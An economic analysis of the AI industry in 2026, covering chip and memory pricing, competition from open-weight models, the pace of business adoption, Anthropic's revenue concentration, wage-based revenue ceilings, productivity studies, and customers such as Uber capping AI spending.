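### Memory makers have raised prices, Nvidia much less

SpaceX's suppliers could demand part of its profit in turn. Memory makers have been the quickest to raise prices. Nishball and colleagues report that memory prices rose sixfold in the year to May 2026. In August, CoreWeave told investors that it was passing higher component prices on to customers and that its own prices had risen by more than its costs.

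Nvidia had hardly raised its prices by May. Nishball and colleagues estimate that its GB300 systems cost $37.4 million per megawatt and its Vera Rubin systems cost $38.1 million, although Vera Rubin has more than twice the performance per watt. They calculate that an owner could rent out a Vera Rubin chip for $4.92 an hour and earn the usual return of about 15.6% a year. A customer using the chip for training could pay up to $12.25 an hour before a GB300 became the better deal. Nvidia's pricing therefore leaves more than $7 an hour per chip for cloud companies and their customers to divide.

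Nishball and colleagues think Nvidia could raise server prices by about 40%, and suggest it holds back to avoid antitrust trouble and to keep customers from switching to other chips. The increase would add roughly $15 million to the price of a megawatt, or $3.8 million a year if investors want an 8% annual return and the chips last five years. This would hurt a cloud company tied to a $10 million contract far more than a lab earning $54 million from its inference compute.

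One way Nvidia can keep more of the money that a megawatt earns is by marking up memory. Part of Vera Rubin's memory plugs into sockets, so Nvidia can price it separately. If Nvidia pays $10 per gigabyte and takes the 60% gross margin that Nishball and colleagues consider reasonable, customers pay $25 per gigabyte.

TSMC, which makes the chips, has also held back from raising prices much, even though its most advanced factories are full. It has traditionally avoided large price increases during booms, to protect its relationships with customers and its profits in downturns. In August, Dylan Patel said TSMC was raising prices "very slowly", while makers of memory and of the substrates that chips sit on were raising theirs quickly. He expects the whole supply chain to follow eventually. Bernstein's October estimates of at most $39.5 billion per gigawatt don't yet show a large price increase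 from Nvidia.

### Can cheaper models push prices down?

Competition between models could instead pass the money to customers, who Dylan Patel thinks already keep most of the value of AI. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the cheapest competitors. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about four months. In May, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 cost $0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, while Opus cost $5 and $25. A company that hosts Kimi doesn't have to pay for developing it, so its price has to cover little more than the compute.

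Nishball and colleagues gave two reasons why this wouldn't destroy the labs' margins. They found open models noticeably worse at real knowledge work, so Kimi put very little pressure on the price of Opus. They also argued that labs had no need to undercut one another because no lab had enough compute to serve the whole market.

But scarce compute protects token prices better than it protects labs' margins, because the same shortage raises the rent on chips. As old contracts expire, more of what customers pay goes to the chips' owners. To keep a high margin after that, a lab needs a model that earns more per megawatt than its competitors' models do.

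Prices since May fit the argument about quality fairly well. Anthropic has cut the price of Opus by only a fifth, and it also sells Fable 5.1 at two and a half times the price of Opus 5.5. Nolan thinks price cuts by competitors may have been one cause of the reductions and discounts that took about $600 million off Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. That is only about 3% of what revenue would otherwise have been. If short-term compute cost two to three times the long-term price, the premium took four to six times as much. (The $600 million doesn't include customers who left for another lab.)

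The OpenRouter data also support the view that quality sets prices, since customers left for better models much more than for cheaper ones. A lab is therefore likely to lose customers when a rival releases a better model.

Revenue from hosting open models is growing fast from a small base. CoreWeave's service for running models grew from $1 million to more than $100 million of booked annual revenue within months of its launch. Customers use it for open models and for models they have adapted themselves. CoreWeave expects at least $250 million by the end of 2026, about 0.3% of Sacra's estimate of Anthropic's run rate in October. But CoreWeave is one of many hosts, and revenue understates the use of open models because a Kimi token cost less than a fifth as much as an Opus token.

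Microsoft may be a more dangerous competitor for OpenAI than any open model. Ontiveros and colleagues report that Microsoft can sell OpenAI's models without paying to train them, and that since April 2026 it no longer owes OpenAI a share of the revenue. But Microsoft is short of compute, partly because it rents so much to OpenAI at about $14 million per megawatt. They think Microsoft could earn over $100 million from the same megawatt by selling the models itself. Even if that estimate is far too high, Microsoft has good reason to charge OpenAI more for new capacity or keep it for itself.

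All of this assumes that compute stays scarce. In June, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. But by late November, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental prices. A lasting glut would reduce what labs pay for new compute, but it would also let their cheaper competitors expand.

### Does expensive compute favor the best model?

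Dwarkesh Patel argues that higher rents could strengthen the leading labs through the Alchian–Allen effect. When the same fixed cost is added to a good product and a mediocre one, the good one becomes cheaper relative to the other. For example, shipping costs the same for good and ordinary apples, so distant buyers have more reason to choose the good ones.

Suppose a task needs the same amount of compute on the best model as on an open one. The lab with the best model charges $4 more than the compute costs, and the host of the open model charges $0.50 more.

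| | Compute costs $1 per task | Compute costs $10 per task |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the best model | $5.00 | $14.00 |
| Price of the open model | $1.50 | $10.50 |
| Best model's price relative to the open model's | 3.3 times | 1.3 times |
| Lab's margin after compute | 80% | 29% |

When compute is expensive, the best model costs customers only a third more than the open model, so more of them should choose it. But the lab still earns $4 per task, and its margin falls from 80% to 29%. To get back to 80%, it would have to charge $50, almost five times the price of the open model.

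A lab can charge the large premium that Dwarkesh Patel expects only if its best model also uses less compute than rival models. If a smaller model can do the same work with less compute, the lab's cost disadvantage grows as compute gets more expensive. For example, if the best model needed three times as much compute as the open one, it would cost $5.50 more per task when compute is cheap and $23.50 more when it is expensive. Many customers would then choose the open model.

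Some customers would stop buying compute altogether. Dwarkesh Patel expects high rents to price out uses such as AI-made short videos. He also recalls that the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet in 1980 that the prices of several metals would rise over the decade, and lost. Patel thinks compute is different because its producers can't expand supply as easily as metal producers could.

His case for much higher rents starts from salaries. He calculates that if an H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the spot price. A reader of his essay objected that Chinese open-weight models offer increasingly similar services at a fraction of the cost. If one of those models could do the engineer's work, the chip might still rent for a great deal, but the chip's owner would collect the money and the leading lab would get very little.

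## How fast can businesses and consumers take up AI?

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, up from 18% around the start of 2026. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold. Most of that growth probably came from customers spending far more on AI rather than from businesses new to it.

How long AI revenue growth can continue depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households, including the changes in work needed to use it. A lab with plenty of chips and the best model may still have to wait for a customer to finish a security review or reorganize a department.

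### Why growth slows around half the market

Economists often describe diffusion with a logistic curve:

share of the eventual market = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here t is time in years, m is the time at which adoption reaches half of the eventual market, and r is the initial growth rate. At any later time, the growth rate is r × (1 − share). At 5% adoption, the growth rate is still 95% of r, so growth looks exponential. The rate falls to half of r at 50% adoption and to a tenth of r at 90%.

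The curve has a simple property that makes it easy to calculate. The ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by the same factor every year. If the ratio triples each year and adoption starts at 5%, the result is:

| Year | Share of the eventual market | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | |
| 1 | 14% | 2.7 times |
| 2 | 32% | 2.4 times |
| 3 | 59% | 1.8 times |
| 4 | 81% | 1.4 times |
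| 5 | 93% | 1.1 times |

A forecaster who extended the growth of year 2 would expect 76% adoption in year 3 and well over 100% in year 4.

Nobody knows how large the eventual AI market will be, which makes the formula hard to apply. Employers pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages, according to Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Dario Amodei, *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026). Generative AI revenue of nearly $200 billion is 0.4% of that. If AI revenue eventually equals a tenth of current wages, it is now at 4% of its market and the slowdown is years away, but if the eventual market is only $400 billion, AI is already halfway there. Nobody can tell from early growth figures whether a market is 0.4% or 4% full, because the growth rates in the two cases differ by less than 4%.

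### More firms and more workers

AI revenue can grow because more people or firms use AI, because each user uses it more, or because firms that use it for one kind of work extend it to others. Each of these can grow at a different rate.

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks US businesses with employees, excluding farms, whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. Until November 2025 it asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about use "in any business function". Poleg, who charts the results, warns against reading the jump in reported use between the two versions as growth.

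The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of businesses used AI in early May, based on the survey's new question. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), citing Goldman Sachs's summary of the survey, puts the latest figure at 25.0% and reports that 28.2% expect to use AI within six months. The share using AI is above 60% in computing and publishing, but was about 14% in retail in May.

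Businesses used to overestimate how quickly they would adopt AI. In 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that TechInformed describes. By late 2025 their forecasts were about right. The latest share is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier, which is decent evidence that adoption has sped up.

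Firm adoption rates count small and large firms equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but those firms had 32% of all employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a separate survey in which about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work in late 2025. This share is higher partly because some workers use AI at firms that haven't formally adopted it.

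Gallup uses a web survey to ask a random sample of adults who work full or part time for US organizations how often they use AI in their role. It weights the answers to match the population. The table combines Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with two earlier rounds of more than 23,000 employees each, from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

| Employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 | Growth over the year |
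|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% | 1.6 times |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 28% | 32% | 1.4 times |
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 50% | 53% | 1.2 times |

Occasional use is the most common and the slowest growing, as the logistic curve would suggest. If daily use followed the same curve toward 100% of employees, it would reach about 25% in August 2027 and 49% in August 2029. The true ceiling is surely lower, since many jobs involve little work a language model can do. In technology, 44% of employees already use AI daily, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and 8% to 17% in the other seven industries Gallup tracks.

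### Consumers are further along

ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, and Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users that month, according to Sacra. The figures aren't comparable, because many monthly users don't open an app every week. In late September, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, about 50% more than the 800 million its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025.

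OpenAI's revenue run rate roughly tripled in the year to August, and revenue per weekly ChatGPT user about doubled, although part of that revenue comes from businesses that don't use ChatGPT.

The research firm Emarketer forecasts that 36.6% of US internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Gemini and 5.4% Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. If every American internet user eventually used ChatGPT, its US growth would already have slowed to 63% of its initial rate. But user numbers are a poor guide to revenue, since few ChatGPT users pay. Anthropic has a higher revenue run rate than OpenAI, with about a seventh as many American users.

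### Existing customers account for most of Anthropic's growth

Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%, according to Sacra, meaning that customers who were already paying a year earlier now pay about nine times as much in total, even though some have left. If this figure covers all customers and the same period as the twelvefold growth in revenue, then for every dollar Anthropic earned a year earlier, it now earns about nine from those same customers and three from new ones. Existing customers would then account for about 8 of the 11 additional dollars, or nearly three-quarters of the growth.

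Most of the revenue comes from a small number of firms. In the twelve months to September, about 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000 each. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, and averaged $2.2 million each. Around 40 million smaller customers paid the rest, an average of about $230 each.

Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and 21% in the third quarter. That implies roughly 29% in the first half, so its dependence on them is falling. In August 2025, VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* raised concerns about its dependence on just two customers. No customer now accounts for more than 10% of revenue, although Dylan Patel mentioned a rumor on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Meta had at one point been close to that share.

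Anthropic's dependence on coding is harder to measure. Claude Code was bringing in nearly $400 million a year in August 2025, according to VentureBeat, and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Futurum Group puts Anthropic's total run rate that month at $14 billion, so Claude Code made up about 18% of it. Coding's total share must have been larger, because other companies also buy Claude's tokens for their coding tools. PitchBook warns that Anthropic's revenue base would narrow if coding in large companies leveled off. Technology firms are also furthest along in adopting AI, so their adoption is the most likely to slow first.

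Customers who have increased their use of AI can also reduce it. Most of Anthropic's customers pay by use, and many contracts let them cut back with little or no notice, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). At the end of September, customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future revenue, which is less than eleven weeks of sales at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic offers discounts to customers who commit to a minimum for several years. Businesses were already uneasy about the cost of AI in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

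### Why adoption takes time

Most firms that use AI still use it for only a few things. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Census Bureau asks about. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52% of adopters), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). A firm that went from three functions to six might double its AI spending without hiring anyone or waiting for a better model.

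Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that startups adopt a product many months before a large company in food sales does. He said an individual developer can start using Claude Code immediately, but in a large company, lawyers have to review the contract, and the product has to pass security and compliance checks. Executives have to be convinced it is worth, say, $50 million, and then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will get it. Someone also has to change security permissions and rewrite the old software that checks code before release. He said Anthropic has conversations about this every day.

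Difficulty getting access to data also slows adoption. An agent that handles invoices needs the company's records, which are often incomplete or spread across several systems. Customers may also object to how a lab handles the data it receives. Mowshowitz lists data retention problems with Anthropic's Fable model among the reasons for the company's weak third quarter.

A company can buy AI access for every employee without every employee using it. Sacra reports that the consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, but doesn't report how many use it. In Gallup's August survey, 49% of employees said their organization had integrated AI, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. In organizations that have integrated AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports AI use are 1.7 times as likely as other employees to use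 it at least a few times a week. Managers' support may increase use, or managers may support AI mostly where it is already useful.

When a business adopts AI, its measured productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Suppose 100 employees of an insurer handle 1,000 claims a day, and the insurer assigns ten of them to redesign the process around AI. The other 90 handle 900 claims, so measured output per employee falls by 10%, because productivity statistics don't count the redesign as output even though it has value. If the new process later lets 100 employees handle 1,300 claims a day, output per employee ends up 30% above where it started. Plotted over time, the dip and the rise look like a J.

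In an interview quoted in SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025), Brynjolfsson said that electricity took about 30 years to produce its boom and that he sees the same pattern with AI. The dip before the boom is awkward for the labs because customers are paying for both the AI and the redesign it requires, but have seen little benefit from either.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption across the economy will take decades, because people and institutions change slowly however good the models become. They separate progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from adoption. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, since someone has to answer for the harm. They also point out that counting the people who have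 tried AI doesn't show how little many of them use it, and Gallup's gap between 53% and 16% supports this.

AI revenue can grow very fast, at least for a while, even if AI spreads slowly through the economy. Anthropic needed only 11,900 large customers to earn $26.1 billion. Large firms are also more likely to use AI than small ones, despite their strict legal and security departments. In the spring, 37% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer, and Lichtenberg reports that growth has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees. Part of the difference arises because a large firm has more departments and needs only one of them to use AI to count as a user. Even so, legal and security reviews can't be the only obstacle, and many small businesses probably haven't found a use that is worth the trouble.

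### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

AI reaches customers through computers they already own, whereas electricity required new wiring and eventually new factory buildings. AI can also do some of the work that adoption still requires. Dylan Patel says that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Fable can help someone set up a server that runs Kimi, a task that would otherwise take some expertise.

Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that diffusion is "cope", an excuse for what models still can't do. If AI really were as capable as an employee, he argued, it should be easier to bring in than a person. Companies hire people all the time, although it is a hassle and they can't be sure who they are getting. An AI can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and a company that has tested one copy can use as many more as it wants.

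Amodei said AI will spread much faster than earlier technologies, but "not infinitely fast". A model can rewrite old software that slows its adoption, but someone has to tell it to, and that takes time. He described two fast exponentials, one for model capability and a later one for the models' spread through the economy. He said that even AI that matched "a country of geniuses in a data center" might produce growth of three to ten times a year. Once AI reached that level, he thought trillions of dollars in revenue could take a year or two to arrive, or possibly five, though he was skeptical that it would take that long. Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic didn't order compute as if tenfold growth would continue.

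He also guessed early in 2026 that Anthropic's growth would slow somewhat during the year. It sped up first, then slowed from July. Sacra estimates that the run rate still grew almost ninefold between the end of 2025 and the end of October, while a tenfold yearly pace would have produced a little under sevenfold growth over the same period.

SiliconANGLE's forecast shows the danger of predicting AI revenue from past technologies. In November 2025 it used the J-curve to explain why revenue would lag far behind capital spending, and it expected Google and Anthropic together to earn about $130 billion from AI in 2030. Less than a year later, Anthropic alone was at $80 billion. The forecast was much too low for companies that sell AI, but the J-curve describes what their customers gain from using it, so the error doesn't refute the J-curve.

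Patel's comparison with hiring also has a weakness. A new employee has legal responsibilities and joins an organization designed for people, whereas an agent needs permissions and supervision that many companies haven't yet worked out and that it can't grant itself. Help with installation should shorten the technical part of adoption much more than the rest.

### Better models or wider use?

You and Bye ask whether the labs' revenue is growing because models are improving or because more people are using what models can already do. Growth from wider use slows after a few years as the market fills, but better models can keep opening new markets. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving now. They also think AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry if OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passed $300 billion a year by August 2027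 and models then stopped improving. That assumes the models available then would have reached less than a third of their market, which nobody can check yet.

They propose instead that revenue follows a series of stacked S-curves. OpenAI had only $28 million in revenue in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised that to a rate of $1 billion a year in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents seem to have started another curve at the end of 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. The next might come from agents that complete large projects or do most kinds of office work.

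Revenue from a new market can hide slowing growth in an old one. Suppose the market in the logistic table is worth $100 billion a year when full. In year 3, its revenue grows 1.8 times, from $32 billion to $59 billion. If a better model opens a second market worth $500 billion that year and immediately reaches 5% of it, total revenue grows 2.6 times, to $84 billion. An investor who saw only the total would not know that the first market was more than half full.

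But for revenue to keep tripling every year, each new market has to be bigger than the last. ChatGPT and capable coding agents arrived three years apart. If new markets kept arriving at that interval, each would have to be 27 times (3 × 3 × 3) as large as the one before, or three times as large if one arrived every year. Either way, three more years of tripling would take generative AI revenue from $200 billion to $5.4 trillion a year, over a tenth of the world's wages.

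Data from early 2026 support the idea of a new curve. Between December and May, the share of businesses using AI stayed between 17% and 20%, and the Census Bureau found no significant change in finance or in the information sector, which includes software publishers. Over about the same period, Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $9 billion to more than $47 billion. Too few businesses started using AI to explain this fivefold increase, so the more likely explanation is that existing users quickly took up a better product. The increase is still partly diffusion, because developers had to learn to work with agents, and it could level off once most of them have.

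New models bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, and Azhar infers from this that they are key to spurring growth. But a customer that switches to the newest Opus may spend the same amount it would have spent on the old one. The change in total spending after a release would be a more useful figure.

The labs' billing records could show whether revenue growth comes from diffusion or from better models, if spending over time were compared across customers who signed up in different months. If growth comes from diffusion, spending should depend mainly on how long a firm has been a customer, so firms that joined in 2026 would follow the same path as those that joined in 2025, a year later. If growth comes from better models, spending should jump for both groups when a major model comes out. The records would also have to separate coding from other work, and growth in the number of employees using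 AI from growth in tokens per employee.

Public data allow rougher tests. OpenAI and Anthropic nearly doubled their combined run rate in the first quarter of 2026 and then doubled it again in about four months, although You and Bye warn against taking the exact dates and figures literally. If both labs held back their best models for another six months and combined revenue still grew at that pace, diffusion would explain the growth better than model progress. A sharp slowdown would suggest that model progress had been driving growth, unless customers had switched to another company's models or run out of budget.

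The surveys could also show a new adoption curve outside coding. After a release that made agents much better at office work, firms in the Census data should report using AI in more business functions, and daily use should grow faster in the seven industries now at 8% to 17% than in technology. If revenue kept rising but those numbers didn't change, the labs would still be selling more to the same programmers.

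## How much is AI worth to the people who pay for it?

Savings on office work in the US could support between about $60 billion and $1.7 trillion of AI revenue a year. The range is wide because nobody knows how much of that work AI can do, or what share of the savings AI sellers can charge for. Economists have measured small productivity gains so far. Since the spring of 2026, several large customers have limited what their employees may spend on AI.

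For a year or two, a company can pay more for AI than it gains from it, because it is experimenting or afraid of falling behind. If the gains stay below what it pays, it will eventually cut back. The value customers get from AI therefore limits revenue in the long run. Revenue will usually be below that limit, because competition between AI providers lets customers keep part of the value.

### A ceiling built from wages

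Much of what AI sells is a substitute for paid work, so a rough ceiling can start from wages:

revenue ceiling = wages for the affected work × share of the work AI can do × saving on that share × part of the saving paid to AI firms

Suppose an insurer pays $1 million a year to people who write reports. If AI can do half of the writing and halves the cost of that part, the insurer saves $250,000 a year before paying for the AI. If the insurer pays the AI firm 40% of those savings, the firm earns $100,000 a year.

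According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the US had 1.69 million software developers in May 2025, who earned $148,100 on average, or $250 billion in total. The six main groups of office jobs (management, business and finance, computing, engineering, law and administrative support) had 48.6 million employees, who earned about $4.6 trillion. All US employees together earned about $10.8 trillion.

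The table's high case is based on an example from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did, which would save 71% of the labor. Applying that saving to every office is very generous, because the council's staff mostly analyzed data and wrote, which makes it close to an ideal case. The low case assumes overall labor savings of 10% for developers and 5% for office work.

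| | Developers, low | Developers, high | All office work, low | All office work, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly wages | $250 billion | $250 billion | $4.6 trillion | $4.6 trillion |
| Share of the work AI can do | 40% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Saving on that share | 25% | 80% | 25% | 80% |
| Part of the saving paid to AI firms | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Revenue ceiling | $6 billion | $90 billion | $58 billion | $1.7 trillion |

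Even the high case for US developers is below the $105 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning in August. The labs can earn more than that because they sell worldwide and for every kind of use. But coding for American employers can't support much further growth on its own, so the labs need other occupations, other countries, or customers who gain something besides lower wage costs.

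Employers worldwide pay over $50 trillion in wages. If office work made up the same share of wages everywhere as it does in the US, the high case would be about $7.7 trillion. That is probably too high, because an hour of work costs much less in poorer countries but a token costs about the same.

The calculation leaves out benefits, the self-employed, and work that nobody would have paid a person to do, which lowers the estimate. Nishball and colleagues write that some of what their analysts now do with agents was impossible for them before. However, the table doesn't subtract the cost of having someone check the AI's work, which raises the estimate.

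Customers would have to pay about $1.3 trillion a year to support $500 billion of annual data-center spending, under the assumptions used earlier for Bain's forecast. The high case for US offices would cover that by itself, but the low case would cover less than a twentieth.

### What would a million AI workers earn?

Some much larger estimates also start from wages. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dwarkesh Patel supposed that a gigawatt could run AI equivalent to about a million office workers. If each did work worth $100,000 a year, the gigawatt would bring in $100 billion a year, or $100 million per megawatt. He found this surprisingly low and thought AI that could do any job would bring in several times as much.

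He also estimates that an H100 chip equal to a software engineer would rent for over $250,000 a year, about ten times its rental price in October. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that is $167 million per megawatt a year.

Both estimates assume that the AI can do the whole job, which Patel said in August was still far off. They also set the price of the AI equal to the wage. An employer who paid $100,000 for compute to replace a $100,000 employee would save nothing and have little reason to switch. If the AI cost half the wage, the gigawatt would earn $50 billion.

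A more serious problem is that wages depend on how many workers there are. Dylan Patel pointed out in the same interview that a million new software engineers would bring down what an engineer costs. How far depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which employers increase the engineering work they buy when its price falls by 1%. If it is constant,

new pay = old pay × (new number of engineers ÷ old number)^(−1/*e*)

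Suppose ten gigawatts add 10 million AI engineers to the 1.69 million human developers in the US, and employers regard the two as interchangeable. There would then be 6.9 times as many engineers.

| Elasticity of demand | Yearly pay per engineer | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3,100 | $3 billion |
| 1 | $21,000 | $21 billion |
| 2 | $56,000 | $56 billion |
| Pay doesn't fall | $148,000 | $148 billion |

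A lab usually pays $10 billion to $15 billion a year to rent a gigawatt of compute, so it would still cover its rent if the elasticity were 1. It wouldn't if the elasticity were 0.5, but compute would move to other work before pay fell that far.

Dwarkesh Patel replies that this objection resembles the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. Economists generally think that skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run, because more workers allow more specialization and more inventions. If the same is true of AI, an engineer, and the chip that replaces one, could stay very valuable. He concedes that AI labor might arrive too fast and in too large a quantity for this to hold.

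However, pay can fall even if the amount of work isn't fixed. With an elasticity of 2, pay per engineer drops by 62% even though employers spend 2.6 times as much on engineering. Immigrants also arrive over many years, enter many occupations, and spend much of their pay where they live. AI engineers would arrive within a few years, at first in one occupation, and their pay would go to labs, cloud companies and chipmakers.

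Patel's reply is stronger over a decade or more, because that gives people time to change jobs and firms time to find new uses for cheap software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that US employment of software developers and testers will grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, though it expects the number of office and administrative support jobs to shrink.

The $100 billion figure might be right for the first gigawatt of AI office workers, but the fiftieth gigawatt would earn less. Dylan Patel expects the world to add 50 gigawatts of AI computing in 2027. If all of it ran AI office workers at a million per gigawatt, it would add 50 million, more than the number of people the US now employs in all six groups.

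### What have studies of productivity found?

Controlled studies give the best evidence on how much work AI saves, but most tested models that are now old. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analyzed experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company that gave randomly chosen developers access to a tool that suggests code. Among the 4,867 developers, those with access completed 26% more tasks. A team could therefore have produced the same output as before with about 21% less labor.

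In 2025, the research organization METR studied 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. This is a good reason to distrust companies' own estimates of what they gain from AI.

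METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, though the uncertainty range for that estimate ran from 38% less to 9% more. Many participants left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the true saving was probably larger.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant team by team. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour. The gains were largest for the least experienced agents and very small for the most experienced.

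Labor savings of 13% to 21% are well above the low case and far below Furman's 71%. None of these studies covers the agents of late 2026, which can often finish a day's programming work on their own.

Data on current use are less reliable. According to figures from Jellyfish, a firm that tracks software teams, the developers who use AI most are twice as productive but use ten times the resources. Suppose an ordinary user's tokens cost $6,000 a year and a heavy user's cost $60,000. The heavy user then produces a second developer's worth of output for an extra $54,000, much less than the cost of hiring someone. But developers who were already more productive may use more AI, and twice as much code isn't necessarily worth twice as much. AIChief reports that Nicholas Arcolano, Jellyfish's head of research, says most companies still can't measure the business value of the code they ship. AI consumption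 per developer rose about 18.6-fold in nine months.

Surveys of whole firms find smaller gains. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. Around 70% of the firms used AI, but over 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity in the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

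In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. That is disappointing after a year in which AI spending grew several-fold. The effect could still have grown at those companies, since the 37% includes small and large gains alike. Productivity can also rise without increasing profit if competition forces firms to pass the savings on to their customers.

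### Does AI show up in national productivity?

*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) reports Furman's estimate that US labor productivity has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019. Furman thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point in total over that period.

According to Furman, some firms are in the dip of the productivity J-curve, most haven't really started using AI, and perhaps 10% have learned to use it and gained a lot. If those 10% had raised their productivity by 5% and the others hadn't changed, the average gain would be 0.5%, which matches his estimate.

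Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more skeptical. He told 冯 that the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 didn't come from total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra equipment and labor can't explain. In 2026 he found that this part had turned negative. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that AI's effect on total productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI.

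By November, Furman thought that a small increase from AI was beginning, but called the signs "debatable and not large". *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) also estimates that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock-market boom. Those gains come from spending, so they would have appeared even if nobody found a use for the finished data centers.

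The measured gain, half a percent of the roughly $30 trillion US economy, is about $150 billion a year. Worldwide generative AI revenue is approaching $200 billion, so the gain is no larger than what customers pay. The comparison is rough, partly because much of that revenue comes from outside the US, and official statistics miss some of the benefit. Still, it gives little support to claims that businesses as a whole already gain many times what they spend.

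Furman expects AI to help raise US productivity growth from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, well short of the 10% some people in Silicon Valley hope for. If AI caused the whole increase, output after five years would be about $1.5 trillion a year higher. If AI firms collected half of that, they would earn $750 billion a year, roughly in the middle of the range for US office work.

### Why are customers setting spending limits?

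Uber gave its engineers Claude Code in December 2025 and encouraged them to use it. By April they had used up the company's 2026 budget for AI coding tools. According to Huxiu's *大厂让程序员卷AI，4个月烧掉全年预算，CTO懵了* (2026), 95% of Uber's engineers used these tools every month, and each engineer's use cost $500 to $2,000 a month. At $1,000 a month each, the tools would cost $72 million a year for 6,000 engineers, or about 2% of what Uber spent on research and development in 2025. The bill was far above budget but small compared with the engineers' pay.

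Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, nevertheless said there was no clear link yet between higher AI spending and successful new features, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Uber’s tech chief says the AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ era is ending*. The company then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool, with exceptions on request, according to 江瀚视野 (2026) in *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？*.

Uber also cut the cost of each task. On its engineering blog, Uber calculates its AI bill by multiplying six factors: users, sessions per user, turns per session, model requests per turn, tokens per request, and cost per token. It wants the first two to grow and works on reducing the other four. *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) describes the main changes. Uber sends small tasks to cheaper models, caps interactive sessions at 400,000 tokens, and shows engineers the running cost of each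 session. It also keeps cached text for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often pause for more than five minutes.

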